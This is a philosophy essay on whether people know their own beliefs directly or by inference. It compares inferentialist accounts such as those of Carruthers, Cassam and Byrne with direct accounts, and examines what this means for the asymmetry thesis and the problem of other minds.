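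An inferentialist could take this to mean that Anna judges her own confidence as she would judge Ben's, by noticing that she hesitated. People probably do this now and then, but we would see the same pattern if observers had learned how confident people behave and confident people didn't need to observe themselves. For example, Anna can tell that Ben is cold by watching him shiver. Ben shivers when he feels cold, but he doesn't find out that he is cold by watching himself.

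### Sharing a capacity without making an inference

If later experiments confirm that people use one capacity to understand their own minds and other people's, we could expect some similarity in how they do the two. It wouldn't follow that every self-ascription is inferred. An accountant can use the same software for her own tax return and a client's, but work out the client's income from a box of receipts and simply remember her own. Similarly, Anna's mindreading capacity might interpret Ben's grumbling but receive her own beliefs directly. Williams and colleagues propose such an arrangement, with one mechanism and two modes of access.

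On almost any view, we should expect some sharing between the two abilities. Even Nichols and Stich's mechanism is no use to Anna unless she understands what believing is. If her concept of belief belongs to her mindreading capacity, damaging that capacity or keeping it busy could prevent her from saying what she believes, even though she detects her beliefs without inference. Peters also expects the two abilities to be linked in childhood, since on his account children learn about belief from other people before they acquire a direct method for themselves.

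For these reasons, Carruthers has to show more than that we use the same capacity for our own minds and others'. He has to show that people use evidence about themselves each time they ascribe a belief to themselves. He could support this by finding that people can't say what they believe when they have no inner speech, feelings or behaviour to interpret. That would show only that self-ascriptions are psychologically inferential. Experiments using brain stimulation or a second task can't establish whether they are also epistemically inferential.

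Having separate capacities for knowing our own minds and other people's would not show that self-knowledge is direct. On Byrne's account, knowing one's own beliefs requires the concept of belief and the ordinary ability to reason, but no skill at interpreting people. If researchers found a man who constantly misunderstood what others believed but could always say what he believed himself, that would be strong evidence against Carruthers's view that one capacity serves for both. Byrne could still say that the man was inferring what he believed from facts about the world.

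## Which differences between self-knowledge and knowledge of others remain

If people normally infer what they believe, the asymmetry thesis is false as stated, because it says that knowledge of one's own thoughts is normally direct. But Anna might still know her own beliefs better than she knows Ben's, or know them in a way that she can't use to find out his. Inferentialists disagree about how much of this asymmetry remains.

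In *Knowledge, Belief, and the Asymmetry Thesis* (2019), Åsa Wikforss argues that the psychologists who doubt that there is an important asymmetry between knowing our own beliefs and knowing other people's are closer to the truth than the philosophers who take one for granted. She accepts that some interesting differences remain, but thinks inference matters both when people ascribe beliefs to themselves and when they ascribe them to others.

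Wikforss's chapter appears in Avramides and Parrott's *Knowing Other Minds* (2019). According to Amy Kind's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wikforss holds that a person's justification for ascribing a belief to herself comes partly from her experience and partly from other evidence, especially her behaviour. On this view, experience usually provides only weak evidence about beliefs, so the person is not much better placed than an observer to know what she believes. Wikforss accepts a stronger asymmetry for sensations.

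### A difference in the kind of evidence

Cassam also thinks that people infer both their own attitudes and other people's, but normally from different kinds of evidence. People sometimes learn about their own attitudes from their behaviour, but not normally, even when the question is hard. They rely on behaviour much more often to learn about someone else's attitudes. Katherine, who wondered whether she wanted another child, relied mainly on her memories and her pang of envy. To find out whether her best friend wants another child, she may have to rely on what the friend says and does.

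Wikforss gives behaviour a larger part in self-knowledge than Cassam does. Cassam's description seems better for ordinary beliefs. Anna can say that Napoleon was born in Corsica, and that she believes it, even if the belief has never affected anything she did. Wikforss draws on the choice-blindness experiments, but their participants relied on a record of their behaviour because a researcher had put it in front of them. Wikforss's description is better for cases like the employer who keeps marking down women's applications. He can't rely on what he says to himself about women, so his marking may be the best evidence he has of what he believes about them.

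A difference in evidence may also preserve some of the old asymmetry. Suppose Katherine knows about her pang of envy without inference, while her friend can learn of it only from Katherine's words or the look on her face. The asymmetry thesis is then true of the pang. Katherine only has to infer her desire from the pang, but her friend has to infer the pang first. So an inferentialist who takes the hybrid view, on which people know their passing feelings directly, still accepts an asymmetry about Katherine's evidence, though not about the desire she infers from it. Less of the asymmetry remains if, as Cassam thinks, people often have to interpret their feelings too. Even then, Katherine has a feeling to interpret, while her friend has no evidence of it until Katherine gives some sign.

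Cassam rejects "reverse asymmetry", the view that knowledge of other minds is direct and self-knowledge indirect. The argument for it is that people say things like "I could see he was in pain", and if they can sometimes simply see what others think or feel, that knowledge might be direct. Cassam replies that seeing what someone thinks can still involve inferring it, as in the case of Marvin and Maria. He adds that people more commonly find out what others think by talking to them.

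### An inference that works only in one's own case

Cassam's conclusion doesn't fit Byrne's version of inferentialism. Anna and Ben may both accept the premise that there will be a third world war, but each can safely infer from this shared evidence only what they themselves believe.

So even if self-knowledge is inferential, people may not know their own minds in the same way as they know others'. If Byrne is right, the asymmetry thesis is false, but Anna still has peculiar access to her beliefs. Barnett and others object that she really infers what she believes from her own judgement, not from the coming war. If they are right, the difference may lie in the evidence after all, since Ben can't use her judgement until she voices it.

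The main accounts of how people know their own beliefs combine directness, peculiar access and privileged access in different ways:

| Account | Is the knowledge direct? | Is there peculiar access? | Is there privileged access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism | Yes | Yes, because of how the mechanism happens to connect | Yes, if the mechanism is reliable |
| Shoemaker's constitutive account | Yes | Yes | Yes, for rational people |
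| Moran's account of making up one's mind | Yes, according to Moran | Yes | Yes, if people believe what they conclude |
| Byrne's doxastic schema | No, though the justification may not come from another belief | Yes | Yes, because the schema always gives a true conclusion |
| Inference from feelings, images and inner speech | No | Only to some of the evidence | Usually, if the evidence is good |
| Interpretive sensory-access theory | No, apart from a few exceptions | Only to some of the evidence | Possibly |
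| Ryle's account | No | No, apart from silent speech | Sometimes, because people often have more information about themselves |

On any of the inferential accounts, people could know their own beliefs as well as defenders of direct self-knowledge suppose. Interpretation does rule out infallibility, but few philosophers still defend that. As Byrne points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people who interpret themselves rely on assumptions about their circumstances and recent behaviour, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. But Byrne sees nothing in Carruthers's theory that prevents people from being much more reliable about themselves than about others, for example because they can get the information they need more easily.

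### Whether more evidence makes people more reliable

Carruthers thinks people have information about themselves that they lack about others, such as their inner speech, but this may not be enough to give them privileged access. In a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from *The Opacity of Mind*, he warns that more evidence doesn't always make people more reliable.

Allen and May (2014) make this point against Carruthers in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?* They note that he seems at one point to suggest that the extra sensory information could preserve privileged access, but they conclude that it isn't clear that his theory can preserve it.

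An invented example shows when extra evidence helps. Katherine wants to know whether she believes that her marriage will last. She has three cues, which are what she says to herself, how the words feel, and what she pictures when she imagines being sixty. Each cue points to yes or no, and she goes with the majority. If the cues are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

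> *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three cues are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If each cue is right 70 per cent of the time, Katherine will be right 78.4 per cent of the time. Her sister has only one cue, Katherine's behaviour, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, so Katherine does better. But if each of Katherine's cues is right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and her sister does better with one cue than Katherine does with three.

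Extra evidence can make Katherine less accurate if she weighs it badly. Suppose her inner speech is right 70 per cent of the time, but the feeling and the picture are each right only 55 per cent of the time. If she goes with the majority, she will be right about 65 per cent of the time, which is less often than if she relied on her inner speech alone. If she knew how reliable each cue was, she would ignore the two weak ones whenever they disagreed with the strong one.

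The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent, and Katherine's may not be. If she badly wants the marriage to last, the wish could affect what she says to herself, how it feels and what she pictures. In the extreme case, the three cues would always agree and would provide no more evidence than one.

So Allen and May are right that extra evidence doesn't guarantee privileged access. But the example also shows that one very good cue is enough for it. When someone asks Anna where Napoleon was born and she says "Corsica" to herself, her answer is probably a much better sign of what she believes than anything Ben could observe. For ordinary beliefs, the reliability of self-knowledge depends mainly on how good this cue is.

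In his comment on Carruthers's essay, Jordi Fernández argues that a defender of the traditional view can admit that people make mistakes about their own thoughts, as long as they make fewer than they do about other people's. An experiment that shows people misreporting an attitude doesn't settle whether they do, unless it also shows how accurately an observer would have judged the same attitude.

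### What friends judge better

Psychologists have made this comparison for personality traits. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, asked 165 people to rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She predicted that people would judge their own less visible traits more accurately than others would, and that others would be more accurate about traits that people strongly want to have or avoid.

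To find out who was right, she needed a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes some of the tests. Participants took an IQ test and held a group discussion without a leader, so the researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute talk about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room in front of stern-looking experimenters. Observers then watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

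People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, according to Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) for the National Humanities Center. They and their friends judged their assertiveness and talkativeness equally well, but friends were better at judging their intelligence and creativity. The friends' ratings were too flattering, but the people whom friends rated highest tended to score highest on the tests, which was not true of the people who rated themselves highest. Vazire thinks people have too much at stake to judge themselves well on such traits.

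In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, she and Matthias Mehl had earlier compared people's ratings of their own everyday behaviour with ratings by people close to them. For four days, participants wore a recorder that switched itself on and off. The two sets of ratings were about equally accurate overall. Participants knew better how much they argued, while the people close to them knew better how often the participants attended class.

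These studies concern traits, and hardly anyone thinks that people know their traits directly. To know whether she is creative, Katherine has to compare her work with other people's, and a friend may make that comparison better than she does. She doesn't need a comparison like that to know whether she believes that the shop is shut. So when friends judge people's traits better than those people do themselves, that is little reason to think they would also judge their beliefs better.

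The pattern is still suggestive. People did better where their feelings were relevant, which we would expect whether they have private evidence or know their feelings directly. They did worse where one answer was much more welcome than another. If the same is true of belief, Anna should have little trouble knowing where she thinks Napoleon was born, but a colleague might know better than the employer does what the employer thinks of women engineers.

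In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on tests of their implicit attitudes toward five social groups. In the usual test, a person sorts words and pictures as fast as she can, and researchers use her speed to estimate how strongly she associates a group with good or bad things. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, although the attitudes people stated when asked directly often didn't match their results. One experiment suggested that participants weren't just guessing how people in general would respond.

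If this is right, a person can know something about her reactions even when she wouldn't endorse them. But she may know it by inference, for example by picturing a member of the group and noticing slight unease. This would fit Cassam's view that people have evidence about themselves that others lack. The test also measures associations, which are not obviously beliefs. The employer might correctly predict that he will be slower to associate women with engineering without knowing whether he believes women are worse engineers.

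### How much there is to be wrong about

How often people are wrong about their beliefs also depends on what a belief is. For Nichols and Stich, Anna believes that Napoleon was born in Corsica if a certain representation is in her belief box, so she has only one thing to get right. On Eric Schwitzgebel's broader view, to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a pattern of dispositions that people associate with believing it. The pattern includes what someone would do, say, feel and infer, and what would occur to her.

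The woman who refused to fly for thirty years and has now read the accident statistics may have only some of the dispositions that go with believing that flying is safe. She says that it is safe and tells her sister to stop worrying. But she still begs her children to take the train, and feels sick when one of them books a flight. On Schwitzgebel's account, it may not be quite right to say either that she believes flying is safe or that she doesn't. If she says "I believe that flying is safe", she has described some of her dispositions correctly and overlooked others.

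She can't examine most of these dispositions by introspection, because many of them concern situations that haven't arisen. Her children may be better than she is at predicting what she would do at the airport, even though she may be the best judge of what she would say about flying. So if belief includes all these dispositions, other people sometimes have better evidence than she does about part of what she believes.

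The dispositional account also weakens the guarantee that Byrne's schema offers, which depends on people believing any premise they reason from. The woman can infer from the safety of flying that her sister has nothing to worry about, even though her other reactions don't fit the belief that flying is safe. If believing requires the whole pattern of dispositions, then reasoning from a premise is only one sign of believing it. Byrne would have to reply either that the woman believes flying is safe despite her other reactions, or that the schema works only for people whose dispositions agree.

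Carruthers criticises a form of this account of belief in *On knowing your own beliefs*, and Smithies's narrower definition of belief avoids the problem. The account also makes little difference to most beliefs. If Anna would say that there is lemonade in the refrigerator, she would almost certainly look there when she wanted some. What she says is therefore good evidence of her other dispositions, and she is unlikely to be wrong about her belief on any of these accounts.

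### Answering for a belief

Some differences between how Anna relates to her own beliefs and how she relates to Ben's have nothing to do with her evidence about what either of them believes. If someone asks Anna why she believes there will be a war, the question normally calls for reasons to expect one. If someone asks her why Ben believes it, she can answer that he reads a gloomy newspaper, without having any opinion about the war herself. She could also say "I only believe it because I read a gloomy newspaper", but she would then have to ask herself whether to go on believing it.

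This is part of what Moran means by the deliberative stance. It doesn't depend on how Anna found out what she believes. The woman who avoided flying might first learn from her own behaviour that she thinks flying is dangerous. Once she knows this, she has to consider whether flying *is* dangerous, and if she concludes that it isn't, she ought to give up the belief. She can argue with her husband about his fear of flying, but she can't change what he believes just by reaching her own conclusion.

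Moran wants to explain how people know their own beliefs, but being answerable for them doesn't by itself explain this. A company director may have to answer for the company's accounts and still need to read them to know what is in them. So an inferentialist can accept everything Moran says about responsibility, but she must reject his further claim that people know their beliefs directly because they are responsible for them.

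*Knowing Yourself Is Something You Do*, a doctoral thesis, also bases the difference on what people can do, arguing that self-knowledge is special because people can act in thought. The thesis denies that self-ascriptions are special because they have no grounds, arguing that people must also ascribe beliefs to others without grounds to understand what others are doing. On this view, self-knowledge would differ from knowledge of others even if both were direct.

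People also seem to explain their own actions differently from other people's. A published reply to Vazire's essay cites research by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people mention mental states less often when they explain or predict their own actions. Someone who cancels a party will say she did it because of the rain, while an observer is more likely to say she did it because she thought it would rain. The reply suggests that people may always know what they think but seldom think about it, since they don't need to know their own beliefs to predict or interpret what they do.

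People also normally accept what a speaker says about her own beliefs without asking for evidence. In *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, Winokur calls this norm first-person authority. Dorit Bar-On explains it without saying that speakers know their own minds especially well. On her view, a person who says "I believe that it's raining" expresses her belief and so shows it to her hearers.

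Carruthers could accept an explanation of this kind, since on his theory people can report a belief without already knowing they have it. Ben can therefore take Anna's statement as a good sign of her belief even if she is no better than he is at interpreting it. Her authority would then come from her being the speaker, which is compatible with inferentialism.

### What privileged self-knowledge is for

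Shoemaker thought that people would find it harder to cooperate if they had neither privileged nor peculiar access to their beliefs. If you had to work out from your behaviour what you believed and wanted, other people could often work it out sooner than you could tell them. Jared Peterson thinks that such access gives people control over what others know about them. A teacher who is pessimistic about a student can hide her pessimism more reliably if she knows about it.

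Winokur argues that knowing our own beliefs better than others do helps us reason with one another. In Winokur's example, Maya believes that climate change is an existential threat and wants to persuade Roman. If she knew her own beliefs no better than Roman does, he could give her a good reason to think that she doesn't really believe this, and that they already agree. She would then have no reason to go on arguing with him, or with anyone else who shared his view. Winokur says, perhaps "somewhat overdramatically", that Roman would have taken her as his "epistemic hostage".

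Roman may not succeed, but even an honest disagreement about what Maya believes would mean they had to compare their evidence about her mind before they could discuss the climate, and they might never get that far. Winokur thinks Cassam's inferentialism has this problem because it gives Maya an advantage only when she happens to have better evidence than Roman and draws the right conclusion from it. People can make this inference badly, and if it is unconscious, she can't show it to Roman for him to check.

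The comparison is less damaging to inferentialism than it seems. Winokur claims only that privileged access protects Maya as a rule, not on every occasion. An inferentialist can say the same about her evidence, because it is no accident that Maya nearly always witnesses what she says to herself about the climate and Roman doesn't. A direct method could also fail her, since a monitoring mechanism is reliable only if it happens to work well.

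Winokur considers the objection that people often accuse each other of self-deception, sometimes with good reason. If Roman tells Maya that she doesn't really love comic books, and only likes the idea of being someone who does, she will usually respond by saying what is good about comic books rather than by offering evidence about her mind. Winokur takes this to show that she isn't relying on the kind of evidence Roman uses. Her response might show only that she would rather talk about comic books, but it fits the idea that people settle such questions by thinking about the world.

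The argument can't show that people actually have privileged and peculiar access, since such access could be useful to people who lack it. Winokur says that readers needn't think the argument shows this. It also doesn't favour direct self-knowledge over every kind of inference. If Maya uses Byrne's schema, she infers that she believes climate change is a threat from the premise that it is a threat. Even if Roman kept telling her that she doesn't believe this, she would have the only premise she needed as long as she still thought climate change was a threat.

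## What happens to the problem of other minds for belief

Anna has assumed that she can know what Ben believes about the rain. Philosophers have often asked how she could, and many start from the contrast between her mind and his. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Anita Avramides quotes Alec Hyslop's view that an asymmetry in what people can know generates the problem of other minds. If people infer their own beliefs too, the problem may change or even disappear.

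### The problem as an argument

For belief, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anna knows directly what she herself believes.
2. She can't know directly what Ben believes, because all she can observe is what he does and says.
3. Ben could do and say the same things without having that belief, or without having any beliefs.
4. So Anna knows what Ben believes only if something justifies her in going from his behaviour to his beliefs.

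The problem of other minds for belief starts with two claims from the asymmetry thesis. The first is that Anna can't know Ben's beliefs directly, which raises the question of how she knows them at all. The second is that she knows her own beliefs directly, which makes the question seem to be about other people in particular. Inferentialists reject the second claim and usually keep the first, so they have to explain how Anna knows her own beliefs as well as how she knows Ben's.

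The third step covers two doubts. Anna may wonder whether Ben thinks it is raining or is only saying so to get out of walking the dog. Or she may wonder whether he is an automaton with no thoughts at all. Avramides calls the everyday doubt "thin" and the philosophical one "thick". Only the thick doubt leads to solipsism, the idea that one is alone in the universe.

Someone can also find the problem puzzling without doubting anything. Gomes, in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, takes his question from Lily Briscoe in *To the Lighthouse*, who wonders how anyone knows anything about people, "sealed as they were". She wants to know where her knowledge of her friends comes from, and isn't worried that they are pretending.

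The idea that we cannot know other people's minds directly may itself come from a theory of self-knowledge. According to *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds*, Crispin Wright argues that philosophers came to posit an inner realm that only its owner can know directly because they tried to explain self-knowledge as a kind of observation. If each person observes her own mind from inside, nobody else can observe it.

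### How Anna can think of Ben's beliefs at all

Thomas Nagel thinks the interesting problem is instead how people can conceive of mental states that are not their own at all. This conceptual problem comes mainly from Wittgenstein, whose examples concern pain. If Anna learned what pain is only by feeling her own, she would have to use the pain she feels as a model for imagining pain she doesn't feel. Saying that Ben has the same thing she has doesn't help. Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock.

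In *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, Gomes asks whether the asymmetry in knowledge creates the problem of other minds. P. F. Strawson wondered how a mental term could have the same sense in "I" and "he" sentences when people verify the two so differently. Gomes answers that this is a difficulty only if a term's meaning depends on how we find out whether it applies, which is a controversial assumption. Cassam and Carruthers can give Strawson a simpler answer about belief, since they think people verify "I believe it's raining" and "He believes it's raining" in broadly similar ways. Byrne can't, because his doxastic schema works only in one's own case, but he can still use Gomes's answer.

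The problem of other minds is less troublesome for belief than for pain, because it isn't plausible that people learn what believing is by noticing how it feels. A child can learn what it is for Sally to think the marble is in the box by learning what Sally saw and where she will look, so the child's concept of belief applies to Sally from the start.

Solving the conceptual problem wouldn't solve the problem about knowledge as well, though Norman Malcolm thought it would, because having a concept doesn't guarantee that it applies to anyone. A child can understand what a witch is supposed to be without having met one. Similarly, Anna could understand what it would be for Ben to have beliefs and still ask how she knows that he has any.

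### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill answered in 1865 that other people have bodies like his and behave in ways that he knows are caused by feelings in his own case, so he concluded that they have feelings too. Anna could reason about belief in the same way. When she says that the shop is shut, she usually believes it. Ben resembles her in many ways, so when he says it, he probably believes it too.

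Many philosophers have objected that nobody could check this conclusion. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, by Hyslop, replies that if Anna could directly confirm the conclusion, she could also directly refute it. These two possibilities cancel out, so the argument is no worse for lacking both.

A second common complaint is that the argument generalises from a single person. A. J. Ayer pointed out that Anna has seen thousands of links between her mental states and her behaviour, not just one. Hyslop and Frank Jackson think this doesn't help, because plenty of Anna's behaviour has no mental state behind it. She can therefore conclude only that *much* human behaviour has one, which would be true even if some of the people she meets had no minds. They argue instead that one case is enough if it can establish a causal link. Hyslop later came to think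 that the link should run from brain states to mental states, because different causes can produce the same behaviour.

All these versions require Anna to pair her beliefs with something else, such as her behaviour. To do that, she has to be able to identify her beliefs without relying on the link she is trying to establish. She can do this if she knows her beliefs directly, but if she infers them, whether she can depends on what she infers them from.

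On a strictly behavioural account of self-knowledge, the argument from analogy is circular. Suppose someone learns that she believes the shop is shut only from hearing herself say so. She must already be assuming that people who say such things usually believe them, which the analogy was supposed to establish. She can't use her own case to support that assumption, because she has no independent way of knowing what she believes.

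If she relies on inner speech and feelings, the circle is less obvious, since she can compare what she says silently with what she does. But she also has to assume that her silent words match her beliefs. On Carruthers's theory, she makes that assumption with a capacity that evolved for understanding other people, using principles that apply to everybody. She would then be applying to herself a way of thinking about others, the reverse of what Mill had in mind.

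The argument from analogy is much stronger on Byrne's account. If Anna infers "I believe that the shop is shut" from the premise that it is shut, she doesn't use any link between belief and behaviour, and her conclusion is bound to be true. She can then notice that she tends to say what she believes. Defenders of the argument have usually assumed that people know their own minds directly, but for belief they need only a secure starting point that is independent of behaviour, which some inferential accounts provide.

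### Inference to the best explanation

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people can believe in other minds for the same sort of reason that physicists believe in electrons, namely that they explain what we observe. He considers three rival explanations and finds them all implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that he alone has mental states that cause his behaviour, and that other people's mental states are of an entirely different nature from his. This inference doesn't require other creatures to resemble us, so Anna could also use it to conclude that a dog thinks its dinner is in the cupboard.

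The explanatory inference seems not to rely on the first-person case. Andrew Melnyk doubts this because he thinks behaviour isn't enough evidence of another mind unless one adds what one knows from one's own. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the worry with pain. An explanation of why somebody winces and cries out may require a state that burns cause and that makes people wince, but it doesn't show that the state hurts.

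This worry is less serious for belief. Anna wants to explain why Ben put his boots on, grumbled and moved the barbecue indoors. A state that represents rain and guides what he does would explain all this, and she doesn't need to know what it is like to be in that state.

Hyslop thinks functionalists also rely on the first-person case. They identify mental states by their causes and effects, but careful observation of these can't prove that other people have minds unless functionalists already know that their theory, which is about everybody's mind, is true of other people. He suspects that they have tacitly tested it on their own experience. If people infer their own beliefs, however, this test doesn't start from anything they know directly. A functionalist who notices that she thought "the washing!" and ran into the garden may conclude that she believed it was raining. She is testing the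 theory on herself as she would on anyone else she had a lot of evidence about.

An inferentialist can therefore give the same explanation in both cases. The hypothesis that people act on how they take things to be explains why Ben put on his boots and why Anna ran for the washing. Evidence about either supports the hypothesis, which Anna can use to understand both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with Gopnik, who holds that children ascribe mental states to themselves on the same model as they do to others.

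In *Direct Knowledge and Other Minds* (2004), Wikforss doubts that beliefs are much like electrons. Scientists can drop a theoretical term if a better theory comes along, but people who stopped saying things like "I'm hungry" and "I think it's going to rain" would have to reconstruct their inner lives. Following Hilary Putnam, she adds that the evidence for a belief, such as "She took her umbrella", already describes an action by somebody with a mind. If we described only the movements of a body, we would lose the action that the belief was meant to explain.

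This is a good objection to the view that Anna first observes a moving body and then infers that it has a mind. But it doesn't rule out a more modest inference. Anna can take for granted that Ben is a person taking an umbrella and still need to infer whether he took it because he thinks it is raining or because he promised to return it.

### Whether the doubt disappears or spreads

If people infer both their own beliefs and other people's, we could conclude that there is no special reason to doubt that we know what others believe. The best argument for this starts from the fact, which nearly everyone accepts, that people usually know what they themselves believe. If they know it by inference, from evidence that could mislead them, then such evidence can be good enough for knowledge of a belief. So the fact that Anna has to infer what Ben believes is not by itself a reason to deny that she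 knows it. Someone who doubts that she knows has to find fault with her particular evidence, and Ben's boots and grumbling are fairly good evidence.

Gomes notes another reason for thinking that the doubt isn't special. A sceptic who suggests that the people around Anna are skilful actors or clever imitations can tell similar stories about anything, such as that the world began five minutes ago, complete with Anna's memories. He quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that it had become harder to believe in a special problem about other minds as opposed to "other anything elses".

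The sceptic can also accept that the two cases are alike and draw the opposite conclusion, that we know neither other people's beliefs nor our own. The words that run through Anna's head could occur even if she didn't believe them, so perhaps she doesn't know what she believes. Descartes could doubt the external world and still be certain of his own mind. If he had to infer his beliefs, they would be open to doubt too, though he might still know directly how things appeared to him. The sceptic can also ask why we were so sure that people know their own beliefs. If we were sure because people seemed to know them directly, an inferentialist needs another reason.

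The sceptic is right that we can have slight doubts about our own beliefs too. The mother who tells herself that her son is innocent can ask whether she really believes it, much as her neighbours might. But to conclude from this that she never knows what she believes, the sceptic has to assume that evidence gives knowledge only when it rules out every other possibility. By that standard, Anna wouldn't know that there is milk in the refrigerator either, so the doubt isn't specific to minds.

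The thick doubt does not extend so easily to oneself. Suppose Anna infers, from any evidence at all, that she has at least one belief. If she believes this conclusion, it is true, because that very belief is one. This holds even if she is wrong about every other belief she ascribes to herself. She has no such guarantee when she believes that Ben has at least one belief. So even if inferentialism is right and Anna infers what she believes just as she infers what Ben believes, the two cases are not completely alike.

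Inferentialism shows that "she only infers it" is not a good objection to Anna's claim to know what Ben thinks, but it doesn't show that her evidence about him is as good as her evidence about herself. A sceptic could still argue that inner speech is a reliable guide to belief and outward speech isn't. But this argument would have to rest on how often people lie or speak carelessly, which we can investigate.

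### Whether we can see what others think

So far Anna has been inferring what Ben believes. Some philosophers deny that she always has to, because they think people can sometimes simply see what others think or feel. Cassam sets out the resulting case against the second half of the asymmetry thesis as follows:

We normally know another person's thoughts by perception. Perceptual knowledge is direct, so we normally know those thoughts directly.

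Fred Dretske argued in *Perception and other minds* (1973) that you can see that a man is angry without seeing his anger, just as you can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. He thought the objection that nobody can see a thought confuses seeing someone's pain with seeing *that* he is in pain. Seeing that a man is angry requires that he wouldn't look angry to you, in these conditions, unless he was. His wife may meet this requirement when a stranger wouldn't, because she knows how he behaves when he is angry.

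According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske thought we presuppose that other people have minds, and he didn't claim that anyone can see that they do. His account therefore answers the thin doubt but not the thick one.

John McDowell thinks we create the problem by assuming that what Anna observes always falls short of Ben's state of mind. McDowell argues that if Ben could behave exactly like this without being in pain, then observing his behaviour can't amount to knowing that he is in pain. He distinguishes a groan that expresses Ben's pain from one that only appears to, even if Anna sometimes can't tell them apart. On his view, when the groan does express pain, she perceives something that couldn't have occurred without the pain. A good actor can still fool her. McDowell takes this to show that her ability to recognise pain is fallible, but he denies that she perceives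 only a groan when the pain is real.

Wikforss thinks McDowell is partly right. Every judgement about other people's minds relies on background beliefs, such as that injuries hurt and that people in pain cry out. But she thinks these beliefs are more like the belief that the world contains lasting objects than like a scientific theory, so a judgement that relies on them may still be direct in a sense. She denies, however, that such judgements are observations. When a woman pours a glass of water and drinks it, we observe that she drinks and infer that she is thirsty. If two people disagree about whether she is thirsty, they can fall back on what she did. Wikforss argues that judgements about what people mean are even less like observations, since we tend to revise our view of what someone meant when they say something baffling.

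Wikforss also rejects McDowell's reason for dividing behaviour into two kinds. He fears that if real and pretended pain had anything observable in common, it could only be the movement of a body, and the sceptic would have won. Wikforss answers that a man in pain and a man pretending both *act as if in pain*. This description already treats them as people with minds, but it doesn't imply that either of them is in pain. So Anna can start from something more than the movement of Ben's body without starting from his pain. This seems right, and it is even more plausible for belief, since someone who says "It's raining" has acted as if he believes it, whether or not he does.

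Cassam once defended a perceptual view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *The Possibility of Knowledge* (2007) combines Dretske's distinction with McDowell's idea that behaviour makes a person's state of mind manifest. In the later paper, Cassam suspects that talk of seeing what someone thinks is only a figure of speech. He still allows that Marvin may see from Maria's face what she thinks of the speaker, but he now holds that this knowledge is also inferential.

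McDowell writes that people can perceive someone's pain "and not just infer" it. Cassam accepts this wording but stresses "just". When Marvin says "I didn't infer it, I could see it", he means that he didn't *merely* infer it, as he might have from a note she left on her chair, but also saw something.

Dretske would probably say it is enough that Maria wouldn't look like that unless she disagreed, even if Marvin has no view about why she looks like that. This is the old dispute between externalists and internalists, and Marvin's case doesn't settle it. *Seeing the anger in someone's face* attributes to Mitchell Green the view that noticing a characteristic facial expression can both justify an unconscious inference to the emotion and enable one to perceive it. So philosophers who agree that Marvin sees what Maria thinks can still disagree about whether he infers it.

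### Understanding what someone says

People usually find out what others believe by listening to them, not by studying their faces. Cassam thinks this knowledge is inferential too, because the speaker's belief best explains their words. Tyler Burge denies that it is inferential, but his view doesn't require anyone to perceive a thought.

Suppose Ben says that the shop is shut, and Anna thinks she understands him. Burge holds that this alone entitles her to suppose the words come from a rational source, unless she has reason to doubt it. She doesn't have to infer this from how Ben looks or from his record as a speaker. Her entitlement is intellectual and doesn't rest on evidence from the senses, even though she hears him speak. Burge concludes that knowledge of another mind can be immediate. On his view, it differs from self-knowledge in that Anna knows the thought in contrast with thoughts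 she knows as her own.

Cassam would object that Anna isn't justified in ascribing the belief to Ben if she thinks his words were a slip of the tongue. Burge can agree, since he says only that she is entitled to her supposition when she has no reason for doubt. As with Marvin and Maria's digestion, it doesn't follow that she had been relying on a belief that nothing was wrong.

Burge's argument seems more useful against the thick doubt than the thin one. A liar is also a rational source, so if Ben is lying about the shop, Anna is right that a rational being is speaking to her but wrong about what he believes. To know his belief, she also needs to be right that he is sincere. She may be entitled to presume his sincerity too, but that needs a separate argument, because a rational speaker can have good reasons to mislead her.

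Ben could also tell Anna that he believes the shop is shut. Gomes, in *Testimony and Other Minds*, argues that taking someone's word can be a basic source of knowledge about that person's mind. One objection is that Anna can learn from Ben's word only if she already knows something about his mind, for example that he means what he says. Gomes denies that this prevents testimony from being a basic source. If he is right, Anna could learn what Ben thinks without seeing or inferring it.

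### The four combinations

The two halves of the asymmetry thesis are independent, so there are four possible views about how people know beliefs.

| Knowledge of one's own beliefs | Knowledge of other people's beliefs | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indirect | Boghossian, Davidson and Moran |
| Direct | Direct, at least sometimes | Burge |
| Indirect | Indirect | Ryle, Carruthers and Cassam |
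| Indirect | Direct | Perhaps nobody; Sartre comes closest |

The table omits Dretske and McDowell because their arguments about other people's minds leave open how people know their own beliefs, and their examples are mostly feelings. Wikforss belongs with Cassam, at least since *Knowledge, Belief, and the Asymmetry Thesis*, and so does Byrne, at least in the psychological sense of "indirect".

Cassam calls the last combination reverse asymmetry. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people need others to acquire a sense of themselves as persons. A man caught doing something shameful is directly aware of the person looking at him, and he becomes fully aware of himself only through that person. This makes awareness of others come first, but that is different from making self-knowledge inferential. Carruthers also thinks that mindreading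 comes first, and on his theory people know both their own minds and other people's by inference.

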